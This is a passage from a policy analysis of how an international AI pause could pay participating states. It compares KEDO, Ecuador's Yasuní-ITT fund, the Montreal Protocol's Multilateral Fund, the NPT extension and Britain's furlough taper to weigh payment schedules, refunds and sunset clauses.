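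The discovery does not explain why the funders stopped the oil while North Korea was still freezing its plutonium programme in return. American politics also mattered. The Republican Party won control of Congress soon after the signing and did not support the agreement, according to an oral history from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. In 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a participant denies that the organisation failed and says that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff".

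The two administrations responded differently to suspected cheating. When American intelligence reported a possible underground nuclear site in 1998, the Clinton administration negotiated access to it and pledged more than 500,000 tons of food in exchange. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had only a suspicion in 1998, but a reported admission in 2002.

The budget figures also count against the idea that President Bush was simply waiting to end the payments. The United States gave $90.5 million for oil in 2002, more than in any earlier year, and the administration had requested another $50 million for 2003. The administration cut its total request for KEDO to $3.5 million only after the board had suspended the oil. Most plausibly, the uranium programme caused the crisis, and the change of government in Washington made a harsh response more likely.

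### The risk of yearly votes

Congress kept approving money for the oil for eight years, so the need for yearly votes did not end the agreement. The oil arrived in full, though late, through at least the 2001 quota. But the yearly votes caused much of the debt and irregular supply, and they let Congress add conditions that North Korea had never accepted.

Wit describes a 1994 letter in which President Clinton tried to reassure North Korea by promising that the United States would provide the oil and the reactors if all else failed. The letter could not bind later Congresses or presidents, and the Senate had not approved the Agreed Framework as a treaty.

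The unknown duration made this weakness more dangerous. If KEDO had been about to finish the first reactor in late 2002, the funders would have been close to their last oil payment and had less to gain by stopping. Instead, they faced several more years of payments at about $80 million or $90 million a year. A longer commitment also has to be maintained through more elections and budgets.

This risk reduces what a recipient should expect to receive. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the funders of an AI pause stop paying for political reasons, whatever the recipient does. The chance that they are still willing to pay is about two thirds after eight years and just over a third after twenty.

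In the earlier example of $10 billion a year, this chance is added to the discount rate and the ending rate in the denominator of the formula. If the pause lasts five years on average, the expected value of the promise falls from $43.5 billion to $35.7 billion, or by 18 percent. If it lasts twenty years on average, the value falls from $125 billion to $77 billion, or by 38 percent. Recipients who expected a long pause would therefore have the most reason to distrust the funders. A fund that collected several years' money at a time would reduce the risk.

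North Korea had some protection against non-payment because it did not have to dismantle its plants until reactor construction was well advanced. It could restart them within months, and this threat helped persuade senators in 1998 that KEDO needed more money. Recipients under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not make a similar threat, because they would lose their large chip clusters if they left. They would probably want some of the money set aside before they joined.

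## Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground indefinitely

In 2007 Rafael Correa, the president of Ecuador, offered to leave a large Amazon oil field untouched forever if other countries paid a fixed sum. The field lies under Yasuní National Park, which has some of the richest wildlife on Earth and is home to indigenous people who live in voluntary isolation. Ecuador's funders would know the whole price in advance, unlike KEDO's members, who had promised oil for an unknown number of years at an unknown price. But the funders had to trust every later government to keep Ecuador's promise.

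### How Ecuador set the price

The Yasuní-ITT Initiative was named after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields, where Ecuador could recover 846 million barrels of heavy crude, about a fifth of its reserves. The fund's terms of reference, reprinted by Parducci Sciacaluga (2010) in *¿Aportar a Fideicomiso Yasuní ITT?*, valued this oil at $7.2 billion. Ecuador asked for at least half of that, $3.6 billion over 13 years, and would bear the other half itself. This was about $277 million a year, or $4.26 for each barrel left in the ground. Burning the oil would have released 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so funders would have paid just under $9 a tonne.

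The value of half the state's oil income depended on the discount rate. *La Iniciativa Yasuní-ITT. Algunos datos básicos* (Ospina Peralta, 2010) describes a projection in which oil sold at $80 a barrel and output reached 107,000 barrels a day in the fifth year, stayed there for 13 years and then declined for 12. The state's income was worth $5.3 billion at a discount rate of 12 percent and $11.1 billion at 6 percent, so half would have been $2.6 billion or $5.6 billion.

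The price also stayed the same when oil became more valuable. The $7.2 billion figure was based on 2007 oil prices, according to UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013). After the government had decided to drill, *Management and Taxation in Environmental Projects* (Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos, 2015) gave the present value of drilling as $18.3 billion. By that estimate, $3.6 billion was about a fifth of what Ecuador would be giving up.

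### The fund and its certificates

On 3 August 2010 Ecuador signed an agreement with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which would hold the contributions in a separate account. The money would first finance renewable power plants. Their operators would then make yearly payments into a second account for conservation, reforestation, social programmes and research. If the plants had been profitable, the fund could have produced income for as long as the oil stayed in the ground, without depending on yearly votes like those that kept KEDO short of money.

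A steering committee of six would decide how to spend the money. The government had three seats, including a chair who could break ties, while donor governments had two and Ecuadorian civil society had one. A 2009 draft had given the government only three of eight seats and made UNDP a co-chair. In January 2010 Correa publicly rejected any infringement of Ecuador's sovereignty over the spending, and the team that had designed the fund resigned.

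In return for a contribution, Ecuador issued a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate for the same amount in dollars. The certificate earned no interest and had no expiry date. If Ecuador decided to look for oil in the ITT fields, it would owe each holder the face value. The committee first set the minimum contribution for a certificate at $100,000, according to UNDP's *Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, but by the end of 2012 Ecuador was issuing them for anything above $50,000. Smaller contributions counted as gifts.

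Each certificate also recorded a number of tonnes of carbon dioxide, calculated from that day's price for a European emission permit. The fund would close once the certificates added up to 407 million tonnes. At $17.66 a tonne, the European price that Ospina Peralta gives, the fund could have accepted $7.2 billion, but at $5 a tonne it would have closed after about $2 billion, well short of its target.

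Ecuador also hoped to sell certificates to polluters as emission permits, but the European market accepted only the kinds of permit recognised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and these did not include the certificates. According to Global Policy Forum, the government also described the certificates as negotiable, so a contributor might have sold one to an investor. But the holder would receive nothing while Ecuador kept its promise, so an investor would have bought a certificate only if they expected Ecuador to break the promise and then repay.

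### Whether repayment would deter a later government

If contributors had paid the full $3.6 billion and a later government had drilled anyway, it would have gained oil worth $7.2 billion and owed $3.6 billion in repayment, leaving it $3.6 billion better off. Repayment could compensate the contributors but not make drilling unprofitable, because Ecuador had asked for only half of the oil's value. The promise would last only while governments were willing to forgo the other half. If the oil was worth $18.3 billion, drilling would have left the government $14.7 billion better off.

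The certificates earned no interest, so the debt would also have lost value over time while the oil remained in the ground. With inflation at 2 percent a year, a repayment of $3.6 billion would be worth about $2.4 billion in today's money after 20 years and $1.3 billion after 50.

Contributors had no good way to enforce repayment. They signed UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, under which they and UNDP would settle disputes "amicably through dialogue". But Ecuador owed the money, not UNDP, and it would repay "as shall be agreed between the Government and the Contributor". UNDP's agreement with Ecuador, the *Memorando de Acuerdo para la Administración y Otros Servicios de Soporte* (2010), let either party take the other to arbitration, normally in Quito, but contributors were not parties to it. UNDP might have brought a claim on their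 behalf, because that agreement also contained the repayment clause, but UNDP had no money of its own at stake.

The agreement treated contributions as the government's resources, so UNDP was not holding the money as a neutral party. If Ecuador broke its promise, any money not yet committed to projects would go towards repaying contributors, and the government would owe the rest.

Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) warned that it was unclear what would happen to money the fund had already spent. This was a little harsh, because the agreement promised to repay the full face value, and Ospina Peralta writes that the finance ministry would provide the money. But the agreement required no reserve for repayment, and a successful fund would have put most of its money into dams and wind farms. If the government had then broken its promise to leave the oil in the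 ground, contributors would have had to rely on that same government's budget for repayment.

### Why governments held back

The government announced far more money than the fund received.

| Date | Announced ($ million) | Deposited ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2011 | 116 | 2.6 |
| August 2012 | 117 | 5.5 |
| August 2013 | about 300 | about 13 |

(The last row includes about $2 million in a separate Ecuadorian trust. The announced totals for 2011 and 2013 come from Mongabay's *Ecuador makes $116 million to not drill for oil in Amazon* (2012) and Ecuador Times.)

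The August 2012 total included $61 million in commitments and $51 million in technical aid that would never pass through the fund. The largest commitment was a debt swap worth about $44 million, in which Italy would cancel debts and Ecuador would put the money into the fund, but $3.9 million of it arrived.

Under the terms of reference, the fund had to receive $100 million by the end of 2011, or Ecuador would refund all contributions not made as gifts. It received less than 3 percent of that. Correa kept the fund open and set a new target of $291 million a year for 2012 and 2013, according to PR Newswire's *President Correa Gives Ecuador's Yasuni-ITT Initiative a Positive Evaluation* (2012). The minimum should have protected early contributors from paying into a scheme that nobody else supported, but Ecuador was able to ignore it.

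Germany gave the clearest reasons for not paying. Its development minister, Dirk Niebel, wrote that the initiative lacked clearly structured goals and did not explain how Ecuador could guarantee it would give up the oil permanently. In June 2011 another German official, Gudrun Kopp, told a parliamentary commission that paying into such a fund would set a precedent that "could ultimately prove very costly", according to For Human Liberation (2012). Pamela Martin, who wrote a book about the initiative, answered that few countries could follow the precedent, because a country would need to be in the tropics and have forests, certified biodiversity and a credible sustainable energy programme.

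Kopp's worry was reasonable, because some supporters wanted to set this precedent. The 2010 analysis in Mongabay argued that the scheme would do little for the climate unless other countries copied it, and suggested Guatemala, Peru, Bolivia and Nigeria as candidates. Germany later offered about $47 million in technical aid outside the fund, so it was evidently willing to spend money in Ecuador and probably objected to paying for a promise to leave oil in the ground.

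Correa also spoke openly of a "Plan B", which was to drill if the money did not come. Other countries had little reason to pay unless they believed this threat, but the preparations that made it believable also suggested that Ecuador might drill after being paid. Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos think that Plan B, the government's progress with drilling in a neighbouring block and its advance sales of oil to China all damaged its credibility. A state that asked for money to join an AI pause could have the same difficulty if it kept its development teams ready to resume.

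Drilling could also move elsewhere. In 2010 the government planned to offer at least ten new oil concessions in another part of the Amazon. Contributors might have protected this park without reducing Ecuador's oil production by much.

Correa replied that people everywhere would benefit from the avoided emissions, so governments everywhere should help to pay, according to COHA's *Yasuni-ITT Trust Fund Update* (2012). After the scheme failed, Ecuador complained that "the world has failed us", as quoted in Almendron's *Ecuador (Continuación)*. The complaint had some merit, since each country would have enjoyed the benefit whether or not it contributed, and even a government that fully trusted Ecuador might have left others to pay. It is unclear from the small deposits whether distrust or this temptation mattered more.

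### What became of the money

Correa ended the initiative on 15 August 2013. In his decree, he called it ineffective because it had raised so little money, according to Geografía Crítica Ecuador's *Informe consolidado consulta previa* (2020). Contributors had deposited about 0.4 percent of the $3.6 billion.

The UN fund had taken in $10.6 million by the end of 2014, according to the accounts in UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*. It never paid for a project, although the committee had conditionally approved a small hydroelectric plant. By the same date UNDP had refunded $8.6 million and had $1.3 million left. If all the refunds went to outside contributors, that $1.3 million was enough to repay the rest of them in full. Ecuador's own payments into the fund and the interest had covered the running costs.

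Repayment therefore seems to have worked, but this was an easy test because the sums were small and almost all of the money was still in the bank. According to Ecuador Times' *The unsuccessful Yasuní initiative cost $ 9.4 million* (2017), government auditors found that Ecuador had allocated $9.4 million of public money to the initiative. That was nearly as much as the UN fund collected.

### Drilling, a referendum and a slow closure

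Ecuador's National Assembly declared drilling in the ITT fields to be in the national interest, and the state company Petroamazonas began production there in 2016. On 20 August 2023, Ecuadorians voted on whether to leave the remaining oil in the ground, and 58.91 percent voted yes, according to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador. The result did not depend on any payment from abroad, which the government had once sought in exchange for not drilling.

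By then it was much more expensive to stop. In December 2023 Petroecuador, the state oil company that had absorbed Petroamazonas, estimated that dismantling the site would cost at least $1.8 billion (Swissinfo, *Desmontar el Bloque 43 podría costar al menos 1.800 millones de dólares*, 2023). This was half the sum Ecuador had originally asked the world to pay for leaving the oil in the ground.

The government had one year to close the field. President Daniel Noboa proposed keeping it open for at least another year to help pay for his fight against criminal gangs. Petroecuador drilled no new wells there, but the field still produced 40,000 barrels a day between January and September 2025, down from 49,000 a year earlier. *Environmental Group Sues Ecuador Government for Not Halting Oil Production* (Richani, 2025) reports these figures and says that the campaign group Yasunidos sued the government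 for ignoring the vote.

Ecuador's governments did not give up the oil income on time, even after a clear vote by the country's own citizens. According to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026), extraction was continuing in August 2026, and the government had submitted a plan to the Constitutional Court that would extend the closure process until 2034. If output stayed at its 2025 level, the ten years after the missed deadline would yield about 146 million barrels, roughly a sixth of the oil Correa had offered to leave in the ground.

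### What a one-off price asks each side to believe

If funders could rely on the certificates, their payments would work like interest-free loans. Funders who could otherwise earn 3 percent on $3.6 billion would together give up $108 million a year for as long as the oil stayed in the ground. If Ecuador started drilling after ten years, they would get their money back and lose only the interest for the ten years of protection, so they would not need to predict how long the promise would last.

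Without a reliable refund, funders would have to predict how likely Ecuador was to start drilling. Suppose the chance was 5 percent each year and the discount rate was 3 percent. The promise would then be worth three eighths of a permanent one, by the formula used earlier for a pause that may end. Funders who valued permanent protection at $3.6 billion should pay only $1.35 billion. On these assumptions, a fully reliable refund would be worth the other $2.25 billion, so the weak arrangements for enforcing it were a serious defect.

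Ecuador had to believe that the agreed sum would still seem fair if oil became much more expensive. It also had to trust that the money would keep coming, because its promise covered the whole field from the first certificate, while the contributions would arrive over 13 years. If the fund had stalled at a tenth of its target, Ecuador would have been leaving all of the oil in the ground for $360 million. It could protect itself by refunding the contributors and drilling. Refunds would cost least when little had been paid in, so the promise was weakest at the start, when Ecuador most needed to persuade others to join.

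Under the Yasuní agreement, Ecuador would owe a refund if it decided to drill for any reason. A buyout for a conditional AI pause would need a more complicated rule, because the pause is supposed to end once developers meet the exit criteria. If a recipient resumed development and said it had met the criteria, someone would have to decide whether it could keep the money.

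## Treaties that set a date to decide again

Ecuador asked funders to pay a single price for a promise with no end date. Governments can instead agree on terms for a limited period and set a date to decide again. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the restrictions stay in force, but every three years donors agree on new contributions to the fund that helps developing countries comply. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had to decide after 25 years how much longer the restriction itself would last.

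### A fund that donors refill every three years

The Montreal Protocol sets dates by which its members must phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries have more time, and in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to cover their extra costs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Every chemical had a timetable, but nobody in 1990 could have said when the fund would make its last payment. Developing countries had to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the original refrigerants, by 2010. Manufacturers replaced some of these with HCFCs, which do less damage but must also almost disappear by 2030. They then replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty, with cuts that continue until 2047, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding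 Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). (TEAP, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, is a group of experts that advises the treaty's members.)

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs a country bears because of the treaty and which appear on a list the members have approved. The list includes converting factories, buying patents and designs, training staff, scrapping equipment early and importing substitutes. The fund's rules also limit how long it covers a substitute's higher running costs, so that switching chemicals does not lead to a permanent subsidy.

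Most of these costs end once a factory has changed over. A country that stops developing frontier AI has no substitute to switch to, so it would lose income every year. An AI compensation fund could still copy the approved list. Canada's cod programme had nothing as strict and paid thousands of people whose work had only partly depended on the closed fishery.

The fund also limits what it can owe each country. Its Executive Committee first agrees with the government on how much of a chemical is eligible for funding. A multi-year agreement then sets targets and a schedule of instalments. For HCFCs, the committee holds back 10 percent of the money for servicing refrigeration equipment until the plan's last year. A country that has agreed to give up HCFCs completely can claim nothing more. If it later decides to use the small amount that the treaty permits between 2030 and 2040, the committee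 may change the country's targets but not its funding. The restriction can therefore last ten years longer than planned without costing the fund more.

### The experts' estimate and the donors' answer

TEAP estimates how much money the fund needs for each three-year period. For 2027 to 2029, it calculated how much each country had to cut its use of HFCs, left out the cuts that existing agreements covered, and multiplied the rest by a standard cost for each industry. It deducted 15 percent from manufacturing costs because the fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory. It then added support costs, averaging 9.6 percent, for the agencies that run the projects, and spread the total over three-year periods.

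TEAP's estimate for 2027–2029 depended more on when countries received funding than on the standard costs it chose. The HFC work would cost $970 million to $1.053 billion in those years if funding came early, and $702 million to $781 million if it came later. Allowing for the higher costs of small firms changed the result by only about $80 million. Over nine years, both schedules add up to about $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion, so TEAP could estimate the total fairly closely, but not how much donors should pay by 2029. An AI fund would have the opposite problem, because its members could estimate the next three years' payments much more easily than the total.

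TEAP's first estimate, including HCFCs and administration, was $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. At talks in Bangkok in July 2026, Australia and the United States objected that the money agreed for the previous period had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates had left a large sum to carry over. Several donors wanted TEAP to start from the amount of chemicals countries actually used rather than the maximum the treaty allowed. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye replied that their needs were growing and that the money should match the estimate. TEAP admitted that it had optimistically assumed all 19 developing countries still outside the HFC agreement would join, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

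The delegates asked for a revised estimate based on six years of past costs. It was only about 4 percent lower than the first, at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Early on 7 November, the members agreed on $695 million, little more than half of TEAP's lowest figure. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from before.

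| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carry-over and interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | 240.0 |
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 99.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 69.6 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 90.0 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 50.0 | 450.0 |
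| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 70.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 40.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | 695.0 |

(The figures up to 2026 come from TEAP and the last row from the Ozone Secretariat.)

Under this system, the donors' total bill for each period stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, even as governments added chemicals to the treaty. A scale based on United Nations dues sets each donor's share, capped at 22 percent. Members also fix exchange rates for each period in advance. KEDO's members, by contrast, had no formula for sharing the cost of North Korea's oil.

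Most of the increase to $965 million for 2024–2026 came from carry-over, and new contributions rose by only 11 percent. The carry-over probably includes $246 million that had been due to the fund in 2018–2020 and that members had set aside for use after 2023. TEAP counts contributions that the fund still expects from the previous period as carry-over. A large total can therefore mean that donors paid late or recipients spent slowly, and it does not show how much donors owed.

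If the $335 million carried forward is what remains of the $965 million, the fund needed about $630 million in three years. This supports the donors' complaint and makes $695 million look more reasonable than it does next to TEAP's estimate. But unspent money is weak evidence that the need was exaggerated, because a country that is slow to submit its plan still has to make the same cuts. On TEAP's first figures, HCFC work and administration alone would take at least $580 million, leaving at most about $115 million for HFC work that TEAP priced at $702 million or more. The Ozone Secretariat calls the settlement "adequate", while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of real needs.

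The members did not loosen any timetable to match the smaller sum. They have also enforced the restrictions. In November 2025 they suspended trade in HCFCs between North Korea and all other members, the first time they had used that penalty. Article 5 of the Protocol gives developing countries some protection if funding falls short, without requiring them to leave the treaty. A government can give notice that it cannot comply because the funding is inadequate, and the other members must then meet to decide what to do. Until they meet, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it.

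### The treaty that came up for extension in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promised never to acquire them. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Article X required members to hold a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

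The United States had wanted a permanent treaty from the beginning and led the campaign for indefinite extension. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, American officials feared that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that tends to act together, would block the extension.

In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. As part of the same package, the members agreed to strengthen the five-yearly review conferences, finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and start negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. The nuclear states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution, which Arab states had sought, called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

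Many of these promises have gone largely unmet. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and they have not negotiated the ban on weapons material. A United Nations process for the Middle East began only in 2018, and Israel has not taken part, as European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* explains. Critics of the 1995 bargain argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage by binding themselves permanently. They could have offered a short extension and asked for progress on disarmament before the next one, but afterwards they could only complain at review conferences.

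Non-nuclear states had less leverage than this suggests. Most of them benefit from the treaty because it stops their neighbours from building nuclear weapons, so they would have harmed themselves by letting it expire. An expiry date would also have given governments a reason to keep the skills and materials for a bomb in case the treaty lapsed. And the renewal decision might have come at a bad time. Another 25-year term would have ended in 2020, two years after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

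The later reviews support both arguments. No review conference since 2010, including the one in 2026, has agreed on a comprehensive final document, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *No outcome no excuse*. The German foundation blames this partly on an imbalance between strict demands about the spread of weapons and too little disarmament. But the treaty remained in force after every failure. It would have ended years ago if its survival had required consensus at each review, although a renewal under Article X would have needed only a majority.

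States frustrated with the NPT could look for other ways to apply pressure without leaving it. In 2017 a group of them negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because disarmament under the NPT was so slow, as the European Leadership Network notes. None of the nuclear powers has joined, so the new treaty does not bind them.

A state may also be unable to take back what it gave up. When Ukraine joined the NPT, it handed the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory to Russia, which pledged to respect its borders and later invaded. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* reports that some observers now think Ukraine was naive. A state that gave up its chip clusters for a promise of later payment would take a similar risk.

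The conferences held every three years under MIRI's draft treaty would also leave the ban in place, so recipients would have to secure their compensation before joining, while their consent still mattered to the funders.

### Why states choose short terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why governments make some agreements permanent and give others an end date. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models an agreement whose parties cannot predict, when they sign, how its benefits will be shared. They learn how the agreement works only by trying it, and they can then renegotiate the shares.

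The simplest version of the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* has two states and two periods, according to a 2011 blog summary. The states can sign one agreement for both periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is costly, and so is breaking an agreement. Each state dislikes risk, so it values an uncertain gain at less than the gain's average.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in each period. The states mean to share this equally, but one will get 8 and the other 2, and neither knows in advance which. If a state's satisfaction rises with the square root of its gain, it values an even chance of 8 or 2 the same as a certain 4.5, because the average of √8 and √2 is √4.5. Renegotiating after the first period would restore the equal split of 5 each, so before signing, the chance to renegotiate is worth up to 0.5 to each state. If the possible shares were 10 and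 0, it would be worth up to 2.5. The more uncertain the benefits, the more renegotiation the states should be willing to pay for.

The model also includes noise, meaning other events whose effects the parties could mistake for those of the agreement. When noise is high, the states learn little from the first period, so a short term is less useful. Koremenos applies the theory to the NPT, whose founders did not know who would join or how the treaty would affect their security and industries. Some feared, for example, that it would obstruct European integration. By 1995 the parties had learned some of the answers from experience, which made a permanent treaty easier to accept.

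Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tests a related theory on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. The theory predicts that states choose a limited term more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more risk-averse, and less often when a limited term is more burdensome. The data strongly support these predictions.

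A later version of the dataset contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn from the treaties registered with the United Nations. One team judged how uncertain the situation behind each agreement was, while another recorded the terms, so that knowing the terms could not influence the judgements of uncertainty. In Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and more than half had a limited duration.

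These data show which terms governments chose, but are weaker evidence that the choice made cooperation last. To argue that it did, Koremenos relies more on cases such as the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which limited exports to support coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large export quotas permanently, while African producers were growing quickly and expected to deserve larger quotas. A limited term let both sides sign, and governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent scheme, because it disliked cartels and was supporting coffee prices mainly to keep its Latin American neighbours on its side in the Cold War.

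A short term can also make an agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) uses a random sample of agreements from several fields and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Part of the difference may be because governments choose permanent terms for harder subjects. Still, a faster negotiation would be valuable if AI companies kept developing more capable systems during the talks.

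For an AI pause, the theory suggests that each review should reconsider how many years of compensation to fund, but leave the yearly amount to a formula. As a pause continues, the parties learn more about how long it may last, but little about what each recipient is losing. If the yearly amount were also open to renegotiation, they could spend every review arguing about losses that none of them can measure.

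### What happens if the parties fail to renew

An AI agreement could put a sunset clause on the payments, the pause or both. The choice matters most when negotiators cannot agree, because it determines what each side is left with.

If the payments lapse while the pause continues, the funder knows the most it can owe. Three years at $10 billion a year come to $30 billion, a figure that a finance ministry can publish and a legislature can approve. The recipient bears the rest of the risk. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow case, the pause has a 54 percent chance of outlasting the three years of payments. If it does, its expected remaining length is about 16 years.

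The funder would also bargain from a stronger position at each renewal, because the recipient would stay bound even if it got nothing. Developing countries were in a similar position in Kigali, where they needed the donors' agreement to get any new money. A government that can stop paying without ending the pause also has less to gain from financing safety research or admitting that the exit criteria have been met, which could weaken the search for an exit. Recipients could ask for a provision like Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, so that a shortage of money would at least oblige the other members to reconsider the restrictions.

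Suppose instead that the pause lapses after five years unless members renew it, while recipients have contracts for ten years of payments. Some of the later payments would be reasonable, since some losses outlast a ban. But a recipient with a vote could help end the pause and still keep the money, so the payments would no longer give it a reason to cooperate. The funders could reduce this problem by paying after the pause only for losses a recipient can document, such as equipment it had to scrap. They could also hold back part of each year's payment until the recipient had completed the full term, much as the Multilateral Fund holds back its last instalment.

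A worse problem with this design is that the pause could expire before AI development was safe enough to resume, and no payment schedule can fix that. Early expiry would be less likely if states renewed the pause by majority vote rather than by consensus, because a single government could not then end it by refusing to renew. States that opposed the extension might still leave, however, unless the treaty penalized withdrawal.

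If the payments and the pause expire together, the recipient is never bound without pay, and the funder never pays for a restriction that has ended. Both sides therefore have a reason to agree on new terms, as coffee producers and their customers did for about 25 years. But a dispute about money could also end the pause. North Korea's plutonium freeze collapsed within weeks of the last oil shipment, even though the agreement had no sunset clause. If governments doubted that they would reach a new agreement, they might also spend the pause's final year preparing to race.

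The price could also rise at each renewal. Koremenos's model assumes that renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned, not changes in their bargaining power. In Gan's model, the longer a pause has lasted, the faster a country that leaves can catch up with a halted rival. A country's threat to leave would therefore become more alarming with each renewal, and it could ask for more money even if its losses had not changed.

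A joint sunset clause would be less dangerous if the parties had to decide well before the money ran out. The Montreal Protocol's members settled their funding for 2027 less than eight weeks before the year began. If an AI fund required a decision twelve months before expiry, and the funders had already deposited the final year's payments, negotiators would have another year to try again after a failed conference, with the pause still in force and the recipients still paid.

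## Britain's furlough scheme and the trouble with declining payments

A funder can avoid ending payments abruptly by using a declining schedule, which reduces them over time by a rule set in advance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government applied one to the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, or furlough, which paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. The payments had been falling for three months when a new lockdown began, and ministers restored most of the cut over a weekend. They reduced the payments again in the summer of 2021, and succeeded because the restrictions were ending.

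### Seven end dates

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that officials were asked to design a wage subsidy on 17 March 2020, and the government announced the scheme three days later. The state would pay 80 percent of a furloughed employee's wages, up to £2,500 a month, plus the employer's pension contributions and national insurance, a payroll tax. The scheme was meant to cover the three months from March to May, but the government moved the end date six times, so it ran for nineteen months.

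| Announced | End date |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2020 | 31 May 2020 |
| April 2020 | 30 June 2020 |
| May 2020 | 31 October 2020 |
| 31 October 2020 | December 2020 |
| November 2020 | 31 March 2021 |
| 17 December 2020 | 30 April 2021 |
| 3 March 2021 | 30 September 2021 |

(The early end dates appear in PayrollOrg's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme Explained*, and the last two announcements in Gowling WLG's *COVID-19 CJRS extension Q&A*.)

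### A taper that met a lockdown

In May 2020 ministers decided that employers would start sharing the cost in August. Employers first took over national insurance and pension contributions, then also paid 10 percent of wages in September and 20 percent in October. Workers still received 80 percent of their pay, so the taper moved costs from the state to employers. For an employee earning £28,000 a year who did no work, the employer's monthly cost rose from nothing in July to £197 in August, £430 in September and £664 in October, according to *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) by HM Treasury and the tax authority, HMRC.

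The government planned to replace furlough on 1 November with a narrower programme, the Job Support Scheme. About two million people were still on furlough in mid-September, according to *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Officials published guidance for the new programme on 31 October, and the government announced another lockdown immediately afterwards. HMRC arranged an extension of furlough that weekend, according to the watchdog's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022).

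The state went back to paying 80 percent of wages, although employers kept paying national insurance and pension contributions. For the employee on £28,000, the employer's monthly cost fell from £664 to £197. The number of furloughed jobs rose again, to five million in January 2021.

Britain could reverse the taper quickly because one government controlled the scheme and could borrow the money. With an AI compensation fund, several funders would have to agree to a reversal, and some would need approval from their legislatures. Meanwhile, recipients would get reduced payments even though the restriction had not eased.

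The government announced the second taper on 3 March 2021, almost four months before it began, in *Changes to the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme from July 2021* (2021). The government's share of wages fell to 70 percent in July and 60 percent in August and September, the same steps as in the first taper. By late July the economy had reopened except for international travel. The scheme still covered about 1.2 million jobs when it closed, but unemployment fell by 79,000 over the next three months. The two tapers were almost identical, and the main difference was that restrictions were ending during the second.

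### Why the cost forecasts missed

The scheme cost about £70 billion and covered 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers. In May 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected it to cost £63 billion to the end of July. City A.M.'s *Job retention scheme could cost £84bn, says UK budget watchdog* reported that the extension to October could raise the cost to £84 billion. The OBR warned that it lacked the detail to estimate the months after July reliably, according to Guernsey Press' *Government borrowing to hit almost £300bn this year, says OBR* (2020).

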